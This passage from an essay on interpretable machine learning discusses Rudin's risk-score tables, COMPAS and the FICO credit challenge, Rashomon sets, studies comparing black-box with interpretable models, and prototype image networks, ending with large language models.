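The risks follow the formula 1/(1 + e<sup>1−score</sup>), the same curve that logistic regression uses. A 22-year-old with two past arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2, with one point for the arrests and one for his age. At 41, with the same record, he would score 0, with one point added for the arrests and one subtracted for his age.

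RiskSLIM looks for the points that minimise the prediction error plus a penalty λ for each feature with nonzero points. Each feature's points can be any whole number from −10 to 10, so 20 features allow about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> tables. Rounding off an ordinary logistic regression is quicker but tends to give inaccurate tables. A doctor who worked with Rudin spent months adding, removing and rounding by hand before the program helped him. RiskSLIM can find the best or nearly best table within minutes for any number of records, but only for a moderate number of features.

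### People, two features and COMPAS

*The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared COMPAS with people who had little or no expertise in criminal justice. Each of 400 people recruited online read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and predicted who would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time. A linear model with only two features, age and number of previous convictions, performed about as well as COMPAS.

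equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, from the company that sells COMPAS, objects that Dressel and Farid had no independent sample on which to validate their results. The company also denies that the risk score uses 137 inputs, saying that most of them describe a defendant's needs and play no part in the prediction. If so, Rudin's contrast between 130 factors and three rules is exaggerated too, along with her estimate of how often a typing error affects the score. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because the company keeps the formula secret.

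In *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment under similar conditions and got nearly identical results, but algorithms beat people in three other datasets. The results from those datasets weaken the claim that anyone can do as well as an algorithm, but they don't affect the comparison between a two-feature model and COMPAS. A score that is right 65% of the time is not hard to match, so that comparison is mostly evidence about COMPAS.

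### The FICO challenge

Credit scoring is a better test because researchers have compared an interpretable model with several strong black boxes on the same loans. In 2018 FICO ran a public competition using about 10,000 applications for home equity credit lines, which let homeowners borrow against their houses. Entrants had to predict from 23 features who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) report that the vast majority of entrants built a black box and explained it afterwards. Rudin, a member of the team, says the instructions told entrants to do this. The team's original entry, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), says only that FICO asked for explanations and didn't necessarily want an interpretable model.

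The team submitted one anyway and won FICO's Recognition Award. Their model sorts the 23 features into ten groups, such as late payments or length of credit history, estimates a risk from each group, and combines the ten:

$$r_k=\sigma\Bigl(b_k+\sum_{p\in P_k}f_p(x_p)\Bigr),\qquad r=\sigma\Bigl(b+\sum_{k=1}^{10}\alpha_k r_k\Bigr)$$

Here *P<sub>k</sub>* is the *k*-th group, *f<sub>p</sub>* gives points for feature *p*, α<sub>*k*</sub> is the weight of the group, the *b* terms are constants and σ turns a total into a probability. Each *f<sub>p</sub>* is a step function. For example, one feature is a risk estimate from an outside source, where higher is better. An applicant below 64 gets 1.80 points towards default, and the points fall in four steps to −1.09 at 81 or above. Where the direction of an effect is known in advance, training constrains every step to follow it, so a better estimate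 never adds points towards default.

Chen and colleagues tested each method on ten held-out groups of loans. They ran the other methods on both the original features and the staircase version, which replaces each feature with yes-or-no questions such as "is the estimate below 64?".

| Model | Accuracy, original features | Accuracy, staircase features | AUC, staircase features |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's model | – | 73.8% | 0.806 |
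| Logistic regression | 69.9% | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| XGBoost (many decision trees combined) | 70.9% | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Small neural network | 68.4% | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| Random forest | 67.9% | 69.7% | 0.757 |

The top four models differed in accuracy by less than a percentage point on the staircase features, and each model's accuracy varied by about two points from one held-out group to another. The staircases raised XGBoost's accuracy by 2.3 points and logistic regression's by 3.2, so preparing the data made a bigger difference than the choice among the top four, as Rudin would predict.

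These results should be treated with some caution, partly because Chen and colleagues built the winning model and also ran the models it was compared with, an arrangement Rudin distrusts when others use it. The applicants were also unusually hard to tell apart, since about half would default and FICO had already screened them as risky. Performance also suffered when a model was too simple. A short set of yes-or-no rules by Dash and others, a notable solution from the same competition, reached 71.1% accuracy but an AUC of only 0.621. The rules ignored most of the credit history and gave no probabilities, so they were poor at ranking applicants by risk.

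### Many good models

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, offer a reason why a simple model often keeps up. They build on an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman, who noticed that many different models usually describe the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. The Rashomon set contains every model that comes close to the best one:

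$$R(F,\theta)=\bigl\{f\in F:\ \hat L(f)\le \hat L(\hat f)+\theta\bigr\}$$

where *L̂* is the error on the training data, *f̂* is the model in *F* with the lowest error, and θ is how much extra error one is willing to accept. The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of *F*. If many models are good enough, the argument goes, a simple one is probably among them.

Semenova and colleagues illustrate this with a family of 100,000 models, from which they draw a smaller "simple" family at random. If 1% of the large family is good enough, 526 random models are enough to include a good one with a probability of at least 99%. If only 0.1% is good enough, it takes 5,156. They call the example artificial, since nobody picks simple models by lottery. Their more general result replaces the lottery with two conditions:

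- *Smoothness*: a small change to a model makes only a small change to its error.
- *Cover*: every complex model has a simple one close to it.

When both conditions hold and the Rashomon set is large enough, the set must contain a simple model. They also show that if a simple model is nearly as good as the best complex one on the whole population, then restricting training to the simple family loses little accuracy.

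An analyst can't check that last assumption, because it concerns people outside her data. The group therefore suggests a rule of thumb, which *Interpretable Machine Learning* repeats. If several different kinds of algorithm perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and searching for an interpretable model is worth the effort. The group found that methods tended to perform similarly on datasets with large Rashomon sets, and that these datasets had accurate simple models. But methods might also perform similarly for other reasons, such as all missing the same pattern.

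In the proofs, a "simple" model is one from a smaller family of models, and people may still be unable to follow it. A large Rashomon set could also consist of slight variations on one complicated formula, so Rudin requires the models in the set to make diverse predictions. The theory therefore gives a good reason to look for an interpretable model but doesn't guarantee finding one.

A large Rashomon set also means that a small change in the data can produce a quite different model. Rudin considers this an advantage, because experts can choose whichever accurate model they find easiest to read. But if two equally accurate models disagree about a loan applicant, the lender's choice between them decides whether she gets the money. This gives a lender that wants to look fair some of the same freedom it would have in choosing among surrogates.

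### Where black boxes win

The pneumonia networks of the 1990s beat logistic regression by 0.09 in AUC, so the claim of equal accuracy depends on which simple method one tries. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested the claim by training three black boxes and four interpretable models on two public datasets. One task was to predict which of 1,044 Portuguese students would fail, so that schools could offer them tutoring. The other was to predict which of about 21,600 houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could inspect them.

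The best black box was about one percentage point more accurate than the best interpretable model on both tasks. But the assessors could visit only a quarter of the houses, so Bell and colleagues also measured precision among the top 25%, the share of the highest-ranked houses that really were expensive. XGBoost, a black box, scored 0.85, and the best interpretable model, a decision tree, scored 0.78. With XGBoost, the assessors would find about 70 additional expensive houses per 1,000 visits. The gap in accuracy was smaller because accuracy counts every house, including the many cheap ones that any model gets right. On the student data, the best models of each kind tied at 0.77.

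Bell and colleagues used only standard decision trees and linear models. A model with staircase features, like the one that did well on the FICO data, might have closed the accuracy gap.

Their user study raises another problem for her position. They recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 in real estate. Each participant saw one black box and one interpretable model, predicted an output and named the most important feature. On average, people did no better with interpretable models, and found them more confusing. Bell and colleagues suspect information overload, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh did. They concede that the question about the most important feature confused some participants. The tasks also took only minutes, so they provide little evidence about whether an expert with more time would find a fault like the asthma effect.

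### Prototype networks

Photographs are a harder case for Rudin, because a short list of pixels explains nothing. Her answer is to copy how experts explain a picture, by pointing to its parts. In *This Looks Like That* (2019), Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and others, including Rudin, added a prototype layer to the end of an image classifier. During training, the layer picks prototypes for each class, which are typical parts of the training pictures, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow. The network then measures how strongly parts of a new picture resemble each prototype and chooses the class with the largest weighted sum of similarities.

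The network adds up the weighted similarities to reach its output, so the explanation they provide isn't post-hoc. According to Rudin, these networks are about as accurate as the black boxes researchers derived them from, though harder to train.

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021), Adrian Hoffmann and others questioned how much a person can learn from such an explanation. They found that a prototype network can rate two image parts as similar when they don't look similar to people. Small, deliberate changes to a picture could make it match the wrong prototype, and even JPEG compression artifacts could distort the similarities. The last step of a prototype network is easy to follow, but the layers that compute the similarities are as opaque as those of other deep networks. A user who reads "this looks like that" will naturally assume that the network relied on the resemblance she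 sees, but it may have relied on something else.

### Large language models

In a 2026 position paper calling for better foundations, Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin and Semenova, still prefer interpretable models "when feasible". But they acknowledge that many modern models, including large language models, "lack known interpretable-by-design formulations", and that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available for them. These models therefore have no known interpretable counterparts with which to compare their accuracy.

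This position is narrower than Rudin and Carlson's "pretty much always" of 2019, though "known" allows that somebody may yet find such a form. It doesn't affect the evidence from tables of loans or arrests, where a lender or a court can still choose a readable model and usually lose little accuracy. But Rudin's stricter rule would not prevent a hospital from using a language model to summarise doctors' notes, because no equally accurate interpretable model is available.
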